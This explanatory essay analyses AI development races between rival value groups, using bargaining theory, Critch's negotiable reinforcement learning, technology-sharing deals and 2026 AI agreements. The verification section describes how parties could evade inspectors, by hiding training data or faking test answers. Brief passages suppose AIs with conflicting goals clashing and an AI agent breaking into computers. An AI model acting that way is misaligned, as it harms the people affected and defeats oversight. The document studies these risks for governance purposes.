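Most people have little time to keep up with a discussion and contribute to it, so *Habermolt* (2026) explores a more drastic use of AI, in which AI representatives deliberate for them. This could give far more people a say. But participants who never heard their opponents might not change their own minds, and the losers would have to trust that their representatives had argued well.

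### Who kept control

In each of the corporate exercises, the company decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic trained an experimental model on all 75 of the public's principles, but did not do this with its commercial models. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that for the models announced in March 2024, the exercise led Anthropic to add one principle, which asks the model to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of those models' other principles were ones Anthropic had already published in May 2023. Anthropic has since written a new constitution, with help from experts in law, philosophy and psychology, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, and publishes it partly so that people can give feedback.

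After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes its survey suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Model Spec. Meta uses its forums to "inform" products and policies. Its clearest example is a speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on harassment and was unrelated to a language model's values. The Collective Intelligence Project, which organised the Global Dialogues, says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used them to question their assumptions and plan tests of AI models. Its account doesn't identify any model that changed as a result.

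Critics argue that such exercises can make a company's rules look legitimate while leaving the company in charge. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, makes a similar objection to Claude's constitution, arguing that Anthropic still decides and that a very thorough document can seem to resolve questions the public should still be debating. Consulting the public could make this worse, because a company can cite a thousand participants in support of a rule it would have adopted anyway.

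The public seems to share some of this distrust. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Most Democrats (79%) and Republicans (68%) supported government involvement in AI. Opposed groups may therefore agree more readily on taking some decisions away from the companies than on what those decisions should be.

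The organisers have answers to at least part of this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the danger of claiming democratic legitimacy, and say they tried not to steer the results. They add that their method doesn't cover how a company is run, and worry that it could distract people from that question. OpenAI argues that it needs more deliberation and expert advice before it makes major changes, because its participants gave their own preferences on particular prompts and did not necessarily consider wider effects, such as large-scale political manipulation. The Collective Intelligence Project wants governments and AI companies to make public input a regular part of decisions about releasing and buying models, and hopes several will do so by 2027.

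OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to turn every survey result into a rule, but it gives a rival little reason to trust whoever reviews the results. If the devout group's engineers asked the secular group for its opinions and then adopted the ones they liked, the secular group would still have most of its motive to build the AI first.

### The missing test

None of these studies measured whether having a say made anyone less willing to race. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of Americans chose slowing development for safety as one of their top three ways to make AI serve humanity, but the survey did not test whether being consulted changed anyone's answer. None of the exercises was a negotiation between rival developers or governments, whose leaders might keep racing even if the public were content.

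An experiment could test more directly whether inclusion calms rivals. Researchers could pair people with opposed religious or political views and have them play a race game in which the winner sets up a chatbot that will advise both sides' communities. Some pairs would first write joint instructions that the winner must give the chatbot. In the other pairs, the winner could write the instructions alone. If the pairs with joint instructions took fewer risks in the race, that would be the first direct evidence from these methods that inclusion calms rivals. The researchers could then let some winners discard the joint instructions, to test whether people still take fewer risks when they know the other side can break its word.

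## Whether a bargain over a shared AI would hold

The devout group and the secular group might agree to build one AI to serve them both. Their contract would need to set how much influence each group has over what the AI does, specify whether that influence can change, and give each group a reason to keep its word. The groups also disagree about facts. The devout group expects people who grow up with a wise AI to turn to God, and the secular group expects them to lose interest in religion. Both groups could therefore expect to gain from a contract whose terms depend on which prediction comes true.

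### Bets inside the contract

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an AI must do if the contract is to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no change to it could help one group without harming another. Each group judges the contract by its own beliefs when it signs. For two groups, the AI must always choose the action with the highest value of

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

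Here *w*₁ is the weight that the contract gives the first group at the start. *P*₁ is the probability that this group's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed since, given what the AI did. *E*₁ is how well the group would expect to do if the AI took the action. The other three symbols mean the same for the second group.

Under this formula, the AI judges each group's interests by that group's own beliefs. If the devout group thinks that public prayer prevents disasters, the AI counts this benefit towards the devout group's interests but not the secular group's. The AI also shifts weight towards whichever group better predicted what the AI has observed.

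Suppose the groups start with equal weights, and the AI will check in ten years whether attendance at worship has risen. The devout group thinks this is 90% likely and the secular group thinks it is 10% likely. If attendance rises, the AI multiplies the devout group's weight by 0.9 and the secular group's by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the devout group wins a second bet with the same probabilities, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01.

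The weights in Harsanyi's weighted sum never change. Fixed weights are enough if the groups share the same beliefs, because *P*₁ and *P*₂ are then always equal and the groups' relative weights stay the same. Harsanyi's rule is thus a special case of Critch's.

Fixed weights can leave both sides worse off when their beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. But a robot with fixed weights will either always split the cake or always favour the same person, because the colour doesn't affect how much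 either of them enjoys cake.

Critch's rule doesn't always give everything to the better forecaster. If Alice and Bob were only 60% sure, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then score 0.6 × 30 = 18, while splitting it would score 20, so the robot would split it. Both would have preferred splitting beforehand too, since each would value a bet for the whole cake at only 18.

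Both groups sign because each expects to win. In the bet on attendance, the devout group thinks it has a 90% chance of ending with a weight of 0.9 and a 10% chance of ending with 0.1, so it expects 0.82 on average. By the same calculation, the secular group also expects 0.82. They can't both be right, since the weights always add up to 1.

An agreement that depends on contradictory forecasts may be a poor way to decide whose values an AI serves. Being good at prediction doesn't make a group's values better, and a rich group can pay for better forecasts than a poor one. Critch admits that the result is somewhat counterintuitive, but argues that groups that refuse such bets pass up terms both would prefer. That argument is good if we care only about what the groups want when they sign, but weaker if we also care about their grandchildren, who may have to live with the result of a bet they didn't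 make.

Under this rule, a group also risks losing weight only for beliefs that make predictions the AI can check. A belief about the afterlife makes none. But a group that is completely certain of a prophecy about this world permanently loses all its weight if the prophecy fails, because the AI multiplies its weight by zero. Devout groups might therefore want to be careful about which beliefs they declare to the AI.

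Critch assumes that each group knows what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, one group may have evidence that the other hasn't seen, and it would make sense for the other group to learn from that evidence before betting against it. Critch suggests that a group could give up some weight in return for such information, but leaves the method for future work.

### When one side loses the bet

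A contract that both groups liked when they signed it can later look very bad to one of them. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests this with a simulated agent that moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One of the agent's two owners wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its steps always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one step in five slips in the wrong direction.

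In the first test, the steps always succeeded. The agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful steps it turned towards goal 1. If one step in five slipped, the chance of eight successes in a row would be only 17% (0.8⁸). The researchers ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the second owner would still expect to get. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second test, steps could slip, and the first one did. The agent immediately stopped giving any weight to the owner who had thought slips impossible.

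Desai and colleagues recognise that an owner in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Their simulated owners could not leave, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not how strong it would be. Critch and Russell likewise say that bets could make negotiations more successful only if the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

The groups could make leaving less tempting by limiting what they can lose. Suppose each group values every doubling of its influence equally. The best policy under Critch's rule then gives each group a share of influence equal to its current weight, so the loser of the bet on attendance would keep 10%. If the groups instead guarantee the loser 25%, each expects a 70% share on average when it signs, compared with 82% without the guarantee. Both would still prefer this to a permanent 50% share. The guarantee makes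 the contract slightly less than Pareto optimal, but it gives the loser more reason to stay.

A group may also try to influence the event it has bet on. Over the ten years, the devout group could work to raise church attendance while the secular group worked to lower it. Critch and Russell say that owners who keep acting in the world after building the machine pose a separate technical challenge, which their theorem doesn't cover. The groups could bet only on things that neither can change, such as the results of physics experiments, but those bets would do little to settle their disagreement.

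### How much each side can demand

Critch's rule doesn't set the starting weights. A contract that serves the devout group and ignores the secular group is also Pareto optimal, since any change would leave the devout group worse off. Critch points out that a group will reject any contract that gives it less than it could get without one.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the standard way to choose among the remaining contracts. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be what an agreement is worth to each side, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what each would get without a deal. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes the product

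(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

as large as possible. He proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The result must be Pareto optimal, and it must treat two sides in identical positions alike. It must not depend on the scale on which either side measures its gains, and removing options that the sides wouldn't have chosen must not change it. The condition about scales is convenient here, because the rule never has to compare how strongly a believer and an atheist feel.

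If the groups are dividing influence and value it in proportion to its size, Nash's solution gives the first group a share of (1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. In the earlier example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race that has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Without a deal, the leader expects 0.4 and its rival expects 0.1. With a deal, the leader gets (1 + 0.4 − 0.1)/2, or 65%, and its rival gets 35%.

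A stronger racer can therefore demand more. If the leader raises its chance of winning to 90%, it expects 0.45 without a deal and its rival expects 0.05, so the leader's share under a deal rises to 70%. The leader gains five percentage points in the bargain, exactly as much as it would have gained in the race, so bargaining late does not weaken the motive to get ahead.

The weaker side gets a better deal when racing is more dangerous. If the race had an 80% chance of disaster, the leader would expect 0.16 without a deal and its rival 0.04, and the leader's share under a deal would fall to 56%. The rival might then oppose research that makes racing safer, because a safer race would weaken its bargaining position.

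Nash's solution also gives less to a group that is easily satisfied. Suppose both groups would get nothing without a deal. If one values a share *x* at *x* and the other values it at √*x*, the first gets two thirds and the second one third. A group that would be happy with a modest share therefore has a reason to hide this.

Critch expects groups to exaggerate what they could get without a deal. If the leader in the first example claimed it could get 0.5 alone and its rival believed this, the leader's share would rise from 65% to 70%. If the leader claimed 0.7 and its rival claimed 0.4, no division could satisfy both claims, and the talks might fail even though both would gain from a deal. Critch worries that difficult negotiations make the sides more likely to give up and build separate machines. A simple formula that both accept early, such as equal shares, may be worth some loss of precision.

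### The temptation to withdraw

The leader's position may improve after it signs. Suppose it agreed to a 65% share when it expected racing to be worth 0.4. Two years later, its engineers think they could finish alone with a 90% chance of beating the rival and a 20% chance of disaster. Leaving the agreement is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than the 0.65 from staying. The leader may have been sincere when it signed, but its promise is no longer credible unless something else holds the leader to it.

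A rival can punish the leader for breaking the bargain as long as it can still go back to racing. That threat disappears if the finished AI gives the leader a decisive advantage. For the bargain to hold after that, the groups would need to have arranged control of the AI beforehand so that neither could change its goals alone.

Joint development is the most direct way to do this. Engineers from both groups would work at the same site, see the same training data and approve every change. The AI could run only if both groups supplied a key. But each group's engineers would also learn how to build an AI of their own, and might steal a copy of the shared one. Requiring two keys would help stop the leader from cheating, but it could also let a group that had lost its bet withhold its key until it got better terms.

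### Checking what an AI values

If the leader builds the AI at its own site, its rival has to rely on inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects. Inspectors need to confirm that a state's declared projects follow the rules and that it has no undeclared large ones. The system is only about as reliable as its weakest step, because a state that wanted to cheat would look for the step where it was least likely to be caught.

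Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips did. Devices attached to the chips could intercept data passing between them, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think that all six could eventually give states meaningful evidence, but that cheats will probably be able to get round the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

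The checks that depend on people are closer to being ready, but they may work badly in a race over values. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. Engineers who believe they are saving souls, or saving the world from theocracy, may have much more reason to keep a secret than engineers whose company is committing fraud.

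Small changes to the AI's goals would be harder to detect. The proposed system is mainly meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and retraining a finished model on a small amount of new material can take far less computing power. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. The secular group could let inspectors examine nearly all of the data and put its own views on marriage in the part they don't see.

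The chip features and the devices that intercept data might help by showing that the model runs only on monitored chips and that inspectors know about every use of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests using strong security to keep a model inside one data centre, then watching the data centre closely.

None of this reveals what the model values. Inspectors can only check rules stated in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code, and "gives the devout group's values a weight of 0.5" is not yet a measurable property. Tests of behaviour would help somewhat, but Baker and colleagues note that current tests for risky behaviour are limited, and that a dishonest developer might recognise when inspectors are testing a public product and fake the answers. Critch's theorem assumes that both groups know exactly what policy the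 machine will follow, but with today's models even the developer doesn't know that.

The groups could instead agree on a training recipe. They would approve the training data, the judges, the constitution and the code, and inspectors would confirm that the finished model came from these and nothing else. If the AI still ended up with goals that neither group wanted, it would be a shared accident, not the result of cheating. This seems the most realistic option, because inspectors would check how the model was made, which may become possible well before anyone can read a model's values directly. Both groups would still need to understand the recipe well enough to notice if the other had slipped something into it.

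*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers an AI evaluator, trusted by both sides, that could examine a secret model and report only whether the model complies. This would need favourable progress in AI, and the groups would first have to agree on who builds the evaluator and how to check what it values. The paper also proposes designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. An AI that refused secret orders to change its own goals would be very useful to the weaker group, if that group could be sure the AI would refuse.

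### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Rivals can also agree that one of them will stop racing in return for some of the other's discoveries. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a deal between a leading state and a lagging one. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

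In the model, each discovery in basic AI brings immediate benefits. One future discovery will produce "transformative AI", but nobody knows which. The state that makes it first gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research sometimes causes failures that hurt both states. Under the deal, the lagging state does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they stop cooperating for good.

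Both states can gain from this bargain. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the lagging state gets useful technology without paying for research, and there are fewer failures because only one state is experimenting.

Offering a lagging state technology can be a better way to stop it racing than offering money. If the leader makes a single payment, the lagging state can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays a little every year, the gap between the two grows until the lagging state can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The lagging state can foresee this, so it would start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Sharing technology keeps the lagging state close enough to race again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing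 can work where payments fail if basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In other cases, only payments work.

Whether sharing is stable depends on how valuable basic AI is and how far apart the states are. If basic AI is worth little, a state that is far enough behind will give up racing, sometimes without any deal. If it is worth a great deal, both states race whatever the gap. Between these extremes, when the stakes of transformative AI are high, sharing is sometimes stable only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states keep the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the lagging state would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader would rather race because it is no longer worried about being overtaken.

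Lowering the stakes can prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader became unwilling to share at any gap, because it no longer feared a race enough. This is awkward for supporters of inclusion, since an inclusive AI is meant to make losing less harmful. If the secular group were leading and knew that the devout group's AI would treat it well, it might see less need to share in exchange for the devout group's restraint. The two groups would have less to gain from winning the race, but its accidents would still hurt both. The model doesn't let states choose how careful to be, so we can't use it to judge whether less hostile racers would have fewer accidents.

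The deal can survive without perfect inspection. In one version of the model, the lagging state can do research in secret, though a failure would expose it. It may still prefer to keep the deal if transformative AI is a long way off, or if failures are very likely or damaging. In another version, the lagging state can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This works for some values of the model's parameters, but an honest leader may run out of discoveries to share through bad luck. Its rival can't distinguish this from cheating, so the deal ends.

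Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between countries that were allowed to have them and countries that weren't. Several of the countries without them could have built a bomb within about a decade. Before the United Nations approved the treaty, the countries without weapons won a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine of the about 40 countries that have been able to build nuclear weapons have them.

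It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the sharing. American and Soviet protection also reduced many countries' need for a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but also evidence that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing dispute over whether the arrangement has done more harm than good. The leading states already had the bomb when they signed, so we can learn little from the treaty about whether a leader would keep sharing while it was still trying to build one.

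The model leaves out the hardest part of a race over values, because it assumes that the lagging state gives up transformative AI altogether and that neither state can act once the leader has built it. Under such a deal, the devout group would get useful technology for some years and then live with whatever the secular group's AI did. To have a say in what the AI did, the devout group would also need a contract about the AI's goals, and it would have to secure its share of control while it could still threaten to race.

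## Remedies that do not require shared values

To share an AI, the devout group and the secular group have to agree on what it should do and find a way to hold each other to it. Instead, each group could have its own AI. Or they could agree only on how fast and how carefully anyone may build AI, while still disagreeing about whose values it should follow.

### An AI for each group

Conitzer and colleagues compare groups with separate AIs to diners who go to different restaurants. They describe two ways to divide people up. Each country might build a system from its own citizens' feedback. Or developers could collect everyone's feedback first and then sort people by their answers, which might put strict parents from the devout and secular groups together.

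Whether separate systems are worth having depends partly on what they cost to build. Suppose each group gets a benefit of 30 from an AI that suits it exactly and 24 from a shared compromise. (The figures are invented.)

| Cost of each system | Two separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 48 − 10 = 38 |
| 20 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 48 − 20 = 28 |

Separate systems are better if a second one costs less than 12, the total benefit the groups lose by compromising. At a cost of 20 they should share, but they still have to divide the cost. Either group could get 10 by building alone, so neither would pay more than 14 towards the shared system. If the secular group asked the devout group to pay 15, the devout group would leave, and both would do worse than if they had split the cost evenly.

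Diners at different restaurants can ignore each other, but the groups' AIs might have to deal with each other over water supplies or school budgets. Conitzer and colleagues warn that AIs with different goals could come into conflict. Even small losses from conflict could make sharing the better choice. If each group lost an average of 1.5 to clashes between the AIs, two systems at a cost of 10 each would be worth 37 in total, less than the 38 from sharing. Conitzer and colleagues hope that research on cooperation between AIs will help, but they still think it might be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

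Another difficulty is that the young woman's parents may want her to ask the devout group's AI about the marriage, while she may prefer the secular group's. Someone has to decide who belongs to which group, at what age people may choose for themselves, and whether parents may find out what their daughter asked, and the two groups disagree about these questions too.

In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt that people keep adding to. Norms differ from patch to patch, so an AI might give one answer about marriage in a devout community and another in a secular one. The stitching is the set of methods that people everywhere use to learn norms, adapt them and settle conflicts. They deny that this is relativism, because these methods can work well or badly whatever the local norms are, and researchers can study them rigorously.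 They mainly want to stop conflicts from escalating to the point of tearing communities apart. They also expect people who quarrel less to have more time and money for new things.

Giving each group its own AI would require much less agreement than a shared AI, because the groups would only have to agree on how to settle disputes and could still disagree about marriage. The shared rules can't be neutral about everything, though. A rule that lets any adult leave her community and consult another AI would suit the secular group better than the devout group. The devout group might still accept it more readily than a rule about what every AI must say.

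### Whether competition can protect users

A group that can't afford its own AI has to use one made by a company with other aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the group may still be well served if there are enough companies and their aims differ in the right way.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. To put numbers on it, suppose drug A is worth 6 to the patient and drug B is worth 5. Each company cares about the patient but adds 4 to the value of its own drug.

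| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 6 | 5 |
| Value to company A | 10 | 5 |
| Value to company B | 6 | 9 |
| Average of the two companies | 8 | 7 |

The average is the patient's value plus 2 for each drug, so it ranks the drugs correctly, even though company B's own ranking is wrong. More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative, for which

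*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

is always within a small error of the user's own utility. *U*₁ measures how much the first company likes an outcome, *k* is the number of companies, and *c* is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The doctor's interests are a blend of the companies' interests, so if honest advice would make her better off, it must also make at least one company better off. Nobody has to work out the weights in the blend for this to hold. That company can win her over by offering the honest advice, so a market in which every AI misleads her is not an equilibrium. In the example, company A would gain by telling her the truth. Collina and colleagues prove that a user who tries all the AIs and picks the best one does nearly as well, in every equilibrium, as she would with an AI that shared her aims. Under further assumptions, the same is true of a user who consults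 all of them before each decision.

They also used survey data to check whether such blends exist. On a wide range of questions, a blend of language models' opinions came closer to human opinions than any single model's did. But a blend can't supply a preference that none of the companies has. If every company would rather the young woman pleased herself than obeyed, every blend would reflect that preference, and competition would not help her parents. This is a serious limitation if Haslett and colleagues are right that Chinese and American models all answer more like Americans.

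Users also differ in what they want. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users and finds that it depends on whether companies can treat each user separately, as they can with chatbots that have accounts and memories. If they can, and if a similar condition about blends holds for each user, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all the companies know.

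Competition can fail completely if each company has to offer everybody the same model, as when it publishes one for anyone to download. Suppose a devout company and a secular company both know which school reform would work. Each gains 1 if its own side's voters choose that reform, and 2 if the other side's voters are too unsure to vote. A company gains 1 by telling everyone the truth and 2 by telling nobody, so both keep quiet and neither side's voters learn anything. With personalised models, each company would inform its own side.

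New users can cause a similar problem. If a user with unusual preferences joins a market with personalised models, the existing users keep their guarantees, but with a single public model, her arrival can give a company a reason to stop informing everyone. Collina and colleagues find that public models can serve everybody if each company's aims are a blend of its users' interests and some further conditions hold. This blend condition is harder to satisfy than the one personalised models need, and its errors in their survey data were about 40% larger.

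### What these results assume about power

In both papers, companies can influence people only through what their AIs say, so no company can ban a rival's AI, buy the rival or threaten its customers. Users in the papers also care only about the outcomes of their own decisions, whereas the devout group cares a great deal about what other people's children learn. The results therefore apply best to a contest for users and are of little use for understanding a contest for a decisive advantage.

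A plan for separate AIs could still reduce the motive to race if each group trusted that it would be allowed to keep its own. Suppose a group would be content with its own AI, whoever finished first, but thinks there is a probability *q* that the first to finish will shut down every other AI and impose its values, an outcome the group considers as bad as a disaster. Losing is then worth 1 − *q*, so the group's enmity is *q*. If *q* is 0.4 for two groups that each know only their own capability, the chance of disaster in the 2013 race model is still 52% (with *μ* = 1). To lower *q*, the groups would need some limit on how far ahead anyone can get.

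### Agreeing on pace and leaving values open

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to first decide whether to rush to build superintelligence, and only then discuss what to do with it. People disagree about religion and politics, but hardly anyone wants everybody to die. Governments could therefore agree on an international ban on building superintelligence without agreeing on whose values an AI should follow. A treaty that also specified those values would give countries many more reasons to reject it.

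Yudkowsky and Soares apply this advice to their own preferred proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. They would include all living people in it, mainly because that is the obvious choice for people who disagree about everything else. But they consider the proposal a distraction for now, and warn that arguing over its details could derail a ban. They say that if leaders must discuss how to use superintelligence, they should avoid any plan that would encourage others to race.

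A ban's weakness is that it depends on leaders believing in the danger. A government that thinks its engineers will probably succeed sees a ban as giving up a prize, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there is no prize. Less worried leaders might agree to a slower pace or stricter tests, but they would still have the same reasons for wanting to win.

In the race model, a group can gain by secretly breaking a promise to take full precautions. Suppose two groups know nothing about anyone's capability, *μ* is 1 and each has an enmity of 0.9. If both keep the promise, each expects a payoff of 0.55. If one secretly lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 while the other keeps its promise, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.58, even after allowing for accidents. If enmity were 0.5 or less, no secret cut in safety would raise a group's expected payoff.

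A safety pact is thus easier to keep when losing matters less to each group. This is a reason to discuss inclusion at some point, though perhaps after signing the pact, so that a religious dispute doesn't prevent an agreement on testing. The drawback of waiting is that if the pact is temporary, each group may spend that time preparing to race when it ends.

### What companies and governments had agreed by November 2026

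In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but neither commitment limits how fast the companies develop AI.

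Gan cites Amodei's objection that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Gan's model suggests that slowing down alone would also achieve fairly little. Suppose three companies each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts its share to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of the reduction that the same cut by all three would bring. But in the model, if all three made the cut, each would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise to slow down together would not hold.

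On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to have four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board

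The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast companies may develop AI. It mentions that governments might later turn the four layers into law, but each company would still choose its own speed.

Better oversight might lead companies to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit disappears because the companies also race harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability instead of 50%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

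A binding limit on speed might conflict with competition law, since companies would be agreeing to hold back their products. Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the race as much. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. The same arrangement would also make it harder for either the devout or the secular group to gain a decisive advantage. But in practice companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals and anyone who wants to use AI to hurt people.

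At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

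The White House announcement did not specify when the US-China AI incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side must tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

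In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, days after Washington had moved to tighten limits on China's access to AI technology. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

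The two governments have found some common ground on accidents and weapons without discussing whose way of life AI should support, which fits part of Yudkowsky and Soares's advice. But the reported commitments don't limit how fast either country develops AI, and Trump has ruled out an international limit. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation that could restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A working incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

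### Which motives each remedy removes

We can compare these remedies with inclusion using the earlier example of a state with an enmity of 0.8. Fear of attack accounts for 0.5 of this enmity, and dislike of how its rival would have people live accounts for the other 0.3. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 concerns its own citizens and 0.1 concerns everybody else, and that the rival's enmity has the same parts. The table gives the chance of disaster in the 2013 model with *μ* = 1, assuming that both states keep their agreements.

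| Remedy | Enmity that remains | States know nothing about capabilities | Each knows only its own capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 38% | 63% |
| Separate AIs | 0.6 | 17% | 58% |
| Inclusive aggregation | 0.5 | 0 | 56% |
| A pact to take full precautions | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each state its own AI addresses its fear for its citizens' way of life, provided that neither state can take over the other. Each state would still care about what happens across the border, and its fear of attack may grow if the rival's AI also controls weapons. Aggregating both states' values addresses the concerns about life at home and across the border. Neither remedy would slow a company racing for money, and the results about markets depend on companies competing for customers.

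A pact on precautions removes none of these motives, so both states would still want to win, and each would have to rely on inspectors to catch the other cheating. But the pact restrains a rival whatever its reason for racing, so nobody has to work out whether a government cares more about security or its way of life. If these states added an inclusive procedure to their pact, their enmity would fall to 0.5, just low enough to make secret cuts to safety unprofitable when neither knows anything about capabilities.
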